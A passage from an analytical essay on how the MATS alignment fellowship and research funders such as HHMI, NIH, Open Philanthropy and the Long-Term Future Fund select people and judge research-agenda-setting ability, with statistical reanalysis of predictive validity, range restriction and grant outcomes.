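| 9 | 55 | 9 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

The adjusted figures assume that the author entered every listed feature. Only the eighth cohort's result is clearly better than chance, since features with no predictive value would match the ninth cohort's result about one time in ten. According to the page's summary, the features explain less than 25% of the variance in every cohort, but the table shows at least 25% for two of the three. The adjusted figures are all below 25%, though the author doesn't mention making an adjustment.

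Most of the predictive power seems to have come from the reviewers' scores. *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?* compares these scores with counts of skills that a language model extracted from applicants' CVs. The four review scores explained 16% and 18% of the variation in ratings in the eighth and ninth cohorts, while the counts explained only 5% and 6%. After adjusting for the number of features, the figures are about 12% for the reviewers in both cohorts and 1% for the counts. This is a reason to be careful about replacing human readers, but it doesn't show how well the 2026 system predicts ratings, because that system graded applications in much more detail than these counts do.

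In the ninth cohort, fellows with a referee from an AI safety organisation got ratings 0.33 points higher than other fellows. But *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* found that knowing whether a fellow had such a referee didn't improve predictions once the model included the reviewers' scores.

### The coding test

For several years MATS has used CodeSignal's test of general programming ability. *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* examines whether scores on the test predicted who got in, and whether they predicted mentors' ratings.

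The analysis measures the first with the area under the curve (AUC), as van Dijk and colleagues did for future PIs. Here the AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen admitted applicant scored higher than a randomly chosen rejected one. Suppose two admitted applicants scored 60 and 50, and three rejected ones scored 55, 52 and 40. The applicant with 60 outscored all three rejected applicants and the one with 50 outscored only the last, so the admitted applicant scored higher in 4 of the 6 possible pairs, and the AUC is 0.67. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect test would give 1. The share of correct decisions also depends on where the selectors put the cut-off and how many people they admit, so an AUC of 0.67 doesn't mean that 67% of decisions would be correct.

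The coding test predicted admission in all three cohorts, with AUCs between 0.70 and 0.78, but its correlations with mentors' ratings were −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02. The author concludes that MATS should drop the test or give it less weight.

Selection could have produced some of this. Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues report in their *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* that 40% of accepted fellows had a perfect coding score, compared with 15% of applicants, and the test can't rank those fellows against each other. Fellows who coded less well must have impressed mentors in some other way, as in the simulated medical school where grades and test scores seemed to conflict among the students admitted. The ratings fit that explanation, because coding scores correlated negatively with commitment to the mission in every cohort (−0.29, −0.33 and −0.14).

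Pooling the three cohorts gives a correlation of about −0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.23 to 0.05, so the better coders among the fellows probably had no noticeable advantage. The test could still be useful for screening out people who can't do the work.

MATS kept a three-to-five-hour coding assessment and an assessment of research taste in its selection for the winter 2027 cohort. The application also included a 20-minute reasoning test.

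### A test of research taste

The research-taste work test is the part of the MATS application process closest to research-leadership judgment. Each mentor or group of mentors decided whether to use it. In 2026, 393 applicants took the test, in which they read a scenario about nanobots and evaluated a hypothetical research direction. *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* compares their results with mentors' choices.

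| Result | Applicants | Average score | Ranked by at least one mentor or group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceeds expectations | 55 | 64.4 | 47% |
| Meets expectations | 173 | 53.2 | 28% |
| Near expectations | 91 | 45.9 | 21% |
| Below expectations | 50 | 34.6 | 12% |
| Flagged for misusing AI | 24 | 64.2 | 12% |

The AUC was 0.63, with an interval from 0.57 to 0.69. If scores in both groups follow bell curves, the groups' averages differ by about half a standard deviation, which accounts for only about 4% of the variation in who got ranked. The composite score had a similar AUC, 0.62, among the same people.

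This is agreement with mentors' choices, not a prediction of performance. Some of the agreement may be circular, because mentors who asked for the test presumably looked at the results, so a high score could have caused a high ranking. They almost certainly knew about the AI flags, since they ranked few of the flagged applicants, even though those applicants scored as high as the top tier.

Those scores are also a problem for anyone who wants to give such a test as a take-home. People who let an AI system do the work scored as well as the best honest applicants, so any who weren't caught probably landed in the top tier.

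Still, the work test appears to measure something. *Work test score distributions & sub-score relationships* gives a correlation of 0.64 between the test's two halves, which is too high for random marking. The test might be measuring good judgment about research, or skill at writing what the graders like. Whichever it is, the composite score hardly captured it, because the correlation between the composite and work test scores was only 0.03.

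Mentors' ratings of the same people would help to settle this, but the analysis appeared before the programme started, and MATS doesn't seem to have published any ratings since. Even with ratings, the sample may be too small to be decisive. If test-takers accepted by mentors got offers at the same rate as everyone else on the mentors' lists, about 70 fellows would have both a taste score and a rating. That sample would have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if the correlation were at least 0.33.

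### How much selection could gain

The breeders' formula gives a rough idea of what all this effort achieves. MATS admitted about 120 of 2,200 applicants, or 5.5%, which is a selection intensity of 2.03. With a validity of 0.4,

average gain = 0.4 × 2.03 = 0.81

The fellows would then average about 0.8 standard deviations above the pool on mentors' ratings.

The validity of 0.4 is a reasonable assumption. The adjusted variance explained corresponds to a correlation of 0.48 in the eighth cohort and 0.35 in the ninth, but to no correlation in the seventh. Nobody has measured the validity of the 2026 process. If it were 0.2, the gain would be 0.4.

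The quartiles in *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* imply that fellows' ratings have a standard deviation of about 1.1 points, and it would be slightly larger among applicants. The gain of 0.8 standard deviations is therefore nearly one point out of ten. If fellows average 7.3, applicants picked at random would average about 6.4.

Getting more applicants would add surprisingly little to the expected gain from selection. Completed applications rose from 878 for the seventh cohort to 2,210 for the tenth, according to *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* At least 76 people took part in the seventh cohort, which gives a selection intensity of about 1.83, compared with 2.03 in 2026. At a validity of 0.4, that increase raised the expected gain by only 0.08 standard deviations. Raising the validity to 0.5 would add 0.2.

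The author thinks ratings have been remarkably stable and that changing the selection process is unlikely to improve them much, but the evidence in the table is less clear. The ninth cohort, the first with partly centralised selection, had an average rating of 7.52, compared with 7.16 for the eighth, and 40% of its fellows scored at least 8, compared with 25%. The difference in averages is about a third of a standard deviation, more than chance would easily produce. But the mentors were also different, and they may have rated more generously.

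### What weakens the estimate

Range restriction probably makes the measured validity too low, because all these correlations come from fellows, who had already been selected. If reviewers' scores varied 1.5 times as much among applicants as among fellows, a correlation of 0.35 among fellows would correspond to 0.49 among all applicants.

The composite score's AUC for predicting which applicants mentors rank falls from 0.82 among all empirical applicants to 0.68 among those in the last stage. The narrower range of scores in the last stage would lower the AUC, but the 0.82 was also inflated because most applicants with low composites never reached a mentor and so couldn't be ranked. MATS sent 118 extra applicants to the last stage despite their low composites, which allows a fairer test. Mentors ranked 11% of them, compared with 24% of everyone at that stage. The composite does identify weaker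 candidates, but it would also have excluded some whom mentors wanted.

The results were less encouraging on an outside test from Anthropic and OpenAI, which jointly ran one group of projects. They gave applicants a five-hour research engineering task that they had designed without reference to the composite. Among the 87 finalists who completed it, the correlation between composite and task score was 0.05, with an interval from −0.17 to 0.26. If composites varied twice as much among all applicants as among these finalists, correcting for that would raise the correlation to only 0.09 and the top of the interval to 0.48. The test provides no evidence that the composite is useful, but the sample is too small to rule out that it is.

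The ratings are a limited measure of performance. *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* found that a single factor accounted for 60% to 69% of the variation in the four ratings. If the ratings were unrelated, no factor would account for more than 25%. The author attributes this to a halo effect, in which a mentor's general impression of someone influences every rating. Able people may also be good at all four things, and we can't tell from the ratings which explanation is right.

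The halo effect matters more here because mentors choose their own fellows. A mentor impressed by an application may still be impressed three months later, which would make applications look more predictive than they are. Differences between strict and generous mentors make applications look less predictive, because they add noise that no application could predict.

None of the four ratings covers choosing problems, which is the biggest weakness for anyone interested in research leads. Many fellows also get little chance to show whether they can choose problems. In winter 2023–24, mentors most commonly shaped their fellows' research, and some assigned a topic or offered a list.

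Fellows write a research plan during the programme, and MATS has it graded. In winter 2023–24, the plan had to describe a risk from AI, explain how the research could reduce it and set out a project. The grades are the closest thing in the data to a measure of agenda-setting. *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* found that they correlated only weakly with mentors' ratings (0.23 in the seventh cohort, 0.11 in the eighth and 0.06 in the ninth) and had almost no relation to whether fellows later published.

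The average of those correlations is about 0.13. If applications predict plans only through the qualities that mentors rate, a gain of 0.81 in ratings would raise plan grades by about 0.1. Unreliable grading could partly explain the weak relationship, since AI safety researchers barely agreed about proposals in Baig and colleagues' study. Even so, selecting people whom mentors will rate highly may do very little to select people who can set an agenda.

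### Why nobody has a comparison group

With a gain of 0.81, fellows would start about 0.86 standard deviations ahead of the people MATS turned down. To find out what the fellowship adds to that lead, MATS would have to follow similar people who didn't attend, and it hasn't published any such comparison.

Mentors rate only the people they supervise, so rejected applicants have no ratings to compare. MATS's career surveys also go only to alumni. MATS encourages rejected applicants to try again and says some get in after many attempts, so a comparison group of rejected applicants can include people who later took part. The same problem complicated the lottery for women economists.

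The other reason is that MATS considers its places too valuable to give out by chance. Rocket and colleagues expect most of the fellowship's impact to come from a few exceptional people and see mentors' time as the main constraint. Of the mentors they surveyed, 95% said taking on another fellow would have slowed their own projects. MATS would "rather risk rejecting a strong participant than admitting a weak participant."

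Choosing some fellows by lottery may weaken a cohort less than it seems. Suppose MATS had admitted the strongest 63 applicants directly in summer 2026 and drawn the other 63 by lot from the next 126 on the list. At a validity of 0.4, the lower half of those 126 would be only about 0.1 standard deviations weaker than the upper half. Since the lottery would replace about half of the upper group, the average loss would be 0.05 standard deviations for each of the 63 places. Three cohorts would produce 189 lottery winners and 189 losers, enough to detect a training effect of 0.3 standard deviations. If Rocket and colleagues are right about rare exceptional people, the average could understate the loss, but most of those people should be among the 63 admitted directly.

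### What fellows gain, by their own account

Most of the evidence so far about what MATS adds comes from participants. In winter 2023–24, fellows rated their research taste at the beginning and end of the ten weeks. A 5 meant noticing when a project was stuck without necessarily finding a better direction, an 8 meant usually finding fruitful directions independently, and a 10 meant being able to lead a research team. The average rating rose by 1.35 points, compared with 1.53 for technical skill and 1.93 for knowledge of other groups' agendas.

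The smaller gain in taste fits Nanda's view that it takes longer to develop, though points on different scales may not be equal. The larger problem is that people tend to report improvement whatever happens. In Pfund and colleagues' trial, mentors who got no training reported almost half as much improvement as those who were trained. MATS mentors also rated their fellows' taste at 7.2 on average, but they did so only once, halfway through, so their ratings can't show change.

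Fellows became much more confident about raising money, which is also part of a research lead's job. At the start, 69% felt unconfident or very unconfident about submitting a grant proposal, and by the end 82% felt confident or very confident. Of the 42 who applied to the Long-Term Future Fund to continue their projects, 30 succeeded. One of the fund's grantmakers had run a workshop for them on how the fund makes decisions, so they may have learned a lot about that funder in particular.

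Most alumni stay in the field. In a 2024 survey by MATS, 78% of respondents were doing alignment research, either in a job or independently. But only 72 people replied, 46% of those who had finished the first four programmes. Depending on what the others were doing, the true share could have been from 36% to 90%. MATS now puts the share of pre-2026 alumni working in the field at 75%.

Some fellows would have done alignment research anyway. When Rocket and colleagues asked fellows what they would otherwise have done that winter, 24% said independent alignment research without a mentor and 13% said alignment research with one. In the 2024 survey, 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" wouldn't have happened without MATS, but that figure combines the two answers, so it's hard to know how many chose "probably".

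The extension after the main programme shows how easily the effect of selection could be mistaken for a benefit of the programme. Counts in *Do application features predict post-program publications?* imply that 75% of fellows from the fifth to eighth cohorts who stayed for an extension had published, compared with 59% of those who didn't. The extra time must have helped, but MATS chooses who stays partly on their mentors' endorsements and the quality of their plans, so those fellows were probably more likely to publish anyway.

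An extension doesn't guarantee a research career either. MATS followed up 18 of the 36 people in its spring 2024 extension about five months later. Eleven were working full-time on AI safety and three had no job. Most had hoped to join a leading AI company, but the follow-up found no clear case of someone with that plan succeeding.

A 2025 survey of MATS alumni gives some idea of how the fellowship helps, though most of the 123 replies came from engaged and successful alumni. Thirty-two people credited the fellowship with improving their research or technical skills, 30 with strengthening their CV, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a reference from their mentor. Skills get less emphasis in the survey page's summary, although they top its table. But several of the other benefits help people get work, and a person could have all of them without getting better at judging research.

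The clearest link to research leadership is alumni who start organisations. In winter 2023–24, mentors thought that 9 of the 56 fellows they assessed could found a new AI safety research organisation within a year. Marius Hobbhahn, a former fellow who runs Apollo Research, says in a MATS announcement that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened" without the fellowship. He is well placed to know, but founders need colleagues, money and encouragement as well as good judgment, and MATS could have made the difference by helping with any of these.

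## What funders learn from backing people

MATS mentors see a fellow for a few months, while a funder may back the same scientist for ten years and see how several of the problems they chose to work on turn out. Funders should therefore be well placed to learn who can set a research agenda. But a grant also lets a scientist try things they otherwise couldn't, so later success may owe as much to the money and freedom as to the person.

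### Long, forgiving grants

In the 1990s the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), an American funder of biomedical research, appointed scientists as investigators for five years at a time. It backed the person, and investigators could change direction without asking permission. The first review was lenient, and those who lost their appointments got time to find other funding. A standard NIH grant usually lasted three to five years and paid for a project the scientist had described in advance.

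*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared 73 HHMI investigators appointed in the mid-1990s with NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious early-career awards. A direct comparison would have favoured HHMI, because it had picked people whose careers were already going well. So the researchers estimated each scientist's chance of an HHMI appointment from their record, and gave more weight to award winners with a higher chance. The usual weight is chance / (1 − chance), so an award winner with a 50% chance counts nine times as much as one with a 10% chance. They then compared how the two groups' output changed over time, which removes any constant difference between the groups, as in Waldinger's study of German mathematicians.

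Judging by the comparison, HHMI investigators published 39% more papers after their appointment than they would have without it, and 96% more papers in the top 1% for citations. They also had 35% more flops, meaning papers cited less than their least-cited paper from before the appointment.

Azoulay and his co-authors see the extra flops as a sign that investigators were taking more risks, and weren't just rising stars whom HHMI had spotted early. The figures support this only weakly. Suppose a scientist would have written 100 papers without HHMI's support, including 5 top papers and 20 flops. With it, they would write 139, including about 10 top papers and 27 flops. Top papers rise from 5% to 7% of the total, but flops stay at about 20%, so the extra flops could come from writing more.

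The investigators changed what they worked on, which is better evidence of risk-taking. The subject terms attached to their papers were newer than those of the comparison group, and shifted more after the appointment. Azoulay told MIT News that for people to branch out, "the researcher has to believe that short-term failure will not be punished."

If he is right, conditions can change which problems a scientist chooses without changing the scientist's judgment. A scientist with good judgment may then have a cautious record because they worked on short grants, and a funder who selects people on their records is partly selecting for the conditions they worked under.

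The study can't fully rule out selection. HHMI's reviewers may have favoured people who were about to do something new, which no publication record would show. The appointment also brings money and prestige, so the effect may not come from tolerance of failure alone. A comparison with finalists who narrowly missed an appointment, like the one for NIH applicants, would deal with the first problem but not the second.

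### How well reviewers pick proposals

The HHMI comparison is also a poor test of how well the reviewers chose, because it controls for as many of the differences they chose on as possible. NIH review scores allow a more direct test. Each application gets a percentile score ranking it against the others the same panel reviewed that year, with 0 the best.

In 2015 the economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha compared reviewers' scores for 137,215 grants funded between 1980 and 2008 with what the grants produced. They left out rejected applications because lack of money would have held those projects back. Grants scored one standard deviation worse (about ten points) than others from the same panel and year received 20% fewer citations. The difference was still 15% after Li and Agha allowed for the applicants' earlier publications and grants, career stage and institution, so reviewers had apparently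 noticed something that wasn't on the CV.

Reviewers did best with exceptional work. The same drop in score was associated with 19% fewer papers in the top 1% for citations and 22% fewer in the top 0.1%. Reviewers "do on average have a clue," the economist Lars Lefgren concludes in Science News' *A peer-reviewed study finds value in peer-reviewed research*.

A year later, Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reached a much gloomier conclusion from the same data. They kept only the 102,740 grants that scored 20 or better, since the NIH now seldom funds anything worse. Within this group, the scores explained about 1% of the variation in output. They would rank a grant from the more-cited half above one from the less-cited half only 54% of the time. Of the grants with a perfect score of 0, 17% produced no citations.

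Both results can be right, because a difference in averages can be large when individual results are still almost unpredictable. Each point of score was worth 9.6 citations in the narrower group, where scores had a standard deviation of about 5.6 points. So

citations gained from a score one standard deviation better = 5.6 × 9.6 = 54

The average grant earned 291 citations, so 54 more is an increase of almost a fifth. But citations varied widely between grants, with a standard deviation of 574. The correlation is therefore about 54 / 574, or 0.09, which means the scores explain a little under 1% of the variation in citations. Following such scores is quite useful to an agency that funds thousands of grants, but it gives almost no help to a funder choosing between two strong applicants.

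Range restriction also makes the scores look less predictive. Percentile scores across all applications have a standard deviation of about 29, roughly five times that of the group Fang and colleagues studied. If the relationship were the same across the full range, the standard correction would raise the correlation from 0.09 to about 0.4. The true figure is probably lower, because Li and Agha found that scores predicted top papers well only near the very top of the range. Nobody can check, since the NIH doesn't fund most of the applications it scores badly.

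The scores also have a limited connection to research-leadership judgment. Reviewers rate a project's importance and novelty, but also its methods, the investigator's skill and the laboratory. Reviewers could predict citations quite well from the methods, investigator and laboratory and still be poor judges of which problems matter.

Fang and colleagues suggest that reviewers might just identify the top 20% of applications, and the funder could then choose among them by lottery, as New Zealand's Health Research Council was already doing for one type of grant. A lottery would also give the funder a fair comparison group.

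### What employers and funders in alignment believe

Alignment has no data on anything like this scale, so most of what its funders and employers say about picking people comes from experience. In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. His report summarises impressions without counting how many people held each view, and MATS has an interest in the answers because it trains the people these organisations hire.

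Employers trusted direct experience of working with a candidate, or a strong reference from a colleague whose standards they knew, more than credentials, interviews or even publications. Ordinary academic references were little use to them because every professor calls their students brilliant. They also said they had to avoid hiring mistakes because they had too few senior researchers to supervise anyone who needed much help.

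This preference is reasonable, but the interviews don't test it. Employers rarely find out how the people they turned down would have done. A trusted reference also depends on having met the right people, so a capable outsider may never get one. Employers may be very sure of their impressions, but Kahneman was also very sure of his assessments of officer candidates, and those predicted performance poorly.

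The report calls research taste perhaps the "most essential and elusive skill to cultivate." Employers complained that a three-month fellowship is often too short to show who can work independently and who does well only under close supervision.

Yet some organisations wanted trials of only four weeks. They would give up most of the research output to screen four or five times as many people. Suppose an employer can try out four people for three months each or sixteen for four weeks each, and hires whoever does best. If performance follows a bell curve, the best of four averages 1.03 standard deviations above the mean on the trial, and the best of sixteen averages 1.77. By the breeders' formula, the short trial leads to a better hire if its validity is at least 1.03 / 1.77, or 58%, of the long trial's. That seems achievable for coding or working with a team, but much less likely for independence,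 because a person may not have to make any major decision about direction in four weeks.

Employers also asked fellowships for a structured evaluation of each fellow by their mentor, with separate ratings for taste, speed, communication and independence. This would be easy to provide, but the four ratings MATS already collects tend to rise and fall together, so an employer might mostly learn whether the mentor was impressed.

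Most technical organisations in the interviews expected people who can create new research directions to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the routine experiments. But they still mainly wanted people who could quickly run experiments on an existing agenda. In earlier interviews by MATS, reported in *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams*, funders of independent researchers similarly preferred more proposals on a few established directions to many speculative new agendas.

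If jobs and grants go mainly to people who follow existing agendas, few newcomers will get the chance to show that they can set one. Organisations may also be poor judges of how many agenda-setters the field needs. One commenter on the earlier interviews compared asking organisations this to asking a company how many chief executives it wants. When a reader asked how well the 2024 report had held up, someone replied on behalf of MATS that nobody had formally checked, but that the report's broad categories still seemed sound.

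### What alignment funders have checked

Coefficient Giving, a large funder of alignment research that was called Open Philanthropy until 2025, has tested how accurately its staff predict the results of grants. Its grant investigators often record predictions when they recommend a grant, such as a 70% chance that the grantee will reach a milestone within a year. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) analysed the 743 of 2,850 predictions that staff had marked true or false by March 2022. The predictions cover all the causes the organisation funds, from farm animal welfare to vaccines.

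The average Brier score was 0.217. Prieto's version of the score counts only one of the two outcomes, so answering 50% every time earns 0.25, half of what it would in the Good Judgment Project. A standard formula splits the score into three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + calibration error

Uncertainty, here 0.25, is the score a forecaster would get by always giving the overall rate at which events happen. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate events that happen from those that don't, and calibration error is the penalty for probabilities that are too high or too low on average. Prieto gives a resolution of 0.037, so the calibration error must be about 0.004, since 0.25 − 0.037 + 0.004 = 0.217.

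Staff knew roughly how much to trust their predictions, except when they were more than 90% sure. They made only eight predictions with that much confidence, and slightly more than half came true. But staff weren't very good at telling which grants would meet expectations. On the Good Judgment Project's scale they would score 0.43, about the same as its untrained volunteers in their first year (0.42), though on quite different questions.

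Staff usually spent seconds or minutes on a prediction, and more careful work might have improved their resolution. But they also chose their own questions and usually judged the outcomes themselves, either of which could have inflated their scores.

Few of Prieto's example predictions have much to do with research judgment. Many concern hiring or whether Open Philanthropy would want to renew the grant. The closest gives a 75% chance that a trusted expert would consider the grantee's work "very good" after two years. Even that outcome would depend on one expert's opinion, and the published results don't show how accurate such predictions were.

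The Long-Term Future Fund, which made smaller and often more speculative grants, published its reasons for many of them. In *Long Term Future Fund April 2019 grant decisions* (2019), for example, its managers say they supported the non-profit Ought because it had a strong team and an approach that seemed interesting and worth trying. It would be useful to know how often such judgments of agendas and people proved correct.

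*2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (Sempere, 2021) was an early attempt to check how grants had turned out. Sempere searched online for the results of 23 grants from two rounds, at least two years after the fund made them, and compared what he found with what one might have expected.

| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
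| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Unsuccessful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Eleven of the 23 grants Sempere reviewed met or beat expectations. He couldn't judge six others, so the true share could be anywhere from 48% to 74%. He had first assumed that grantees with nothing online had failed, but some had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find. He also left out five grants because of conflicts of interest.

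He noticed that people who had already done the kind of work they were applying to do seemed to succeed much more often. That would support selecting on track record, but he gives no figures for the two groups, and familiar projects may be easier to finish. The grants also varied widely. His two published examples were grants for videos about AI alignment and for a community centre in Moscow, neither of which involved setting a research agenda.

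A manager of the fund had expected to do most follow-up when grantees applied again. Waiting until then saves effort and gives the evaluation a purpose, but it misses people who gave up or no longer needed the money. Another manager later said the fund had commissioned some outside evaluations and was unhappy with the results. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which uses panels of recommenders to choose its grants, doesn't seem to have published any follow-up of this kind.

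Some of the experience these funders built up may now be lost. In 2026, *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* announced that the Long-Term Future Fund's managers were stepping back and closing the fund. Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, has a new team. Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds* says the charity evaluated the old fund in 2023 but doesn't think its conclusion applies to the new one, which it will probably review in early 2027.

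EA Funds, which runs the new fund, promises money that is early, fast and "tolerant of failure." That sounds like HHMI's approach, but the typical grant is between $10,000 and $150,000. A researcher with a year's salary and no assurance of another may still feel safer choosing a project that will show results before the money runs out.

Grantmakers, like researchers, need good feedback to improve their judgment. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) estimates that only a few dozen people make grants in the field, many with little professional experience. It also finds no systematic data on whether the field is short of leaders and founders. With so few follow-ups, a new grantmaker could spend years choosing research leads and learn mainly which choices their colleagues agree with.

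### How MATS chooses its mentors

Mentors largely determine what MATS fellows work on, so choosing mentors is close to choosing research agendas. For the winter 2024–25 programme, 87 people applied to be mentors and asked for a total of 223 fellows, but MATS had room for about 80. MATS asked expert advisors to decide which mentors deserved places. It listed about 100 possible advisors, invited 30 and got 12, from research groups, AI companies, policy organisations and funders.

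The advisors rated applicants from 1 to 10, mostly within their own specialities, and the median applicant had four ratings. MATS generally accepted everyone with an average of at least 7, and some with averages between 5 and 7 to broaden the range of research. It also used ratings from returning mentors' former fellows and from its own research managers to decide how many fellows those mentors should have. MATS calls this a "chain of trust", in which its staff choose advisors, advisors choose mentors, and mentors choose fellows.

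Averaging advisors' ratings helps if the advisors disagree at random. If two advisors' ratings of the same person correlate at 0.2, the average of four ratings has a reliability of 0.5. But averaging doesn't correct for opinions the advisors share. Six of the 12 advisors worked on AI control or on testing systems by attacking them. MATS acknowledges that its advisors may have had biases, which is one reason it made exceptions for neglected areas. MATS accepted 11 of 18 applicants in oversight and control but only 7 of 24 in interpretability. The difference could reflect the quality of the applicants, the advisors' views about which research matters, or MATS's own efforts to balance the programme.

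MATS also selects mentors, who direct the research, much less strictly than fellows, who carry it out. It accepted about 38 mentors, or 44% of applicants, a selection intensity of 0.9, compared with 2.03 for the summer 2026 fellows. Prospective mentors are already established researchers, though, so their pool is stronger to begin with.

Some readers objected that they couldn't judge the process from summary statistics about anonymous advisors. MATS had kept the names private so that advisors would be frank, but later published most of them. The named advisors include Neel Nanda and Marius Hobbhahn and, for the following summer, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, one of the five participants in Refine. Outsiders can use the names to decide whether they trust the advisors' taste, but they can't tell from the names whether the advisors pick good agendas.

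MATS could begin to test that with records it already has. It could ask researchers who don't know the advisors' ratings to assess what came of each mentor applicant's agenda five years later. This would include rejected applicants, many of whom will have pursued their agendas anyway. With 87 applicants, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.3 between the ratings and the later assessments.
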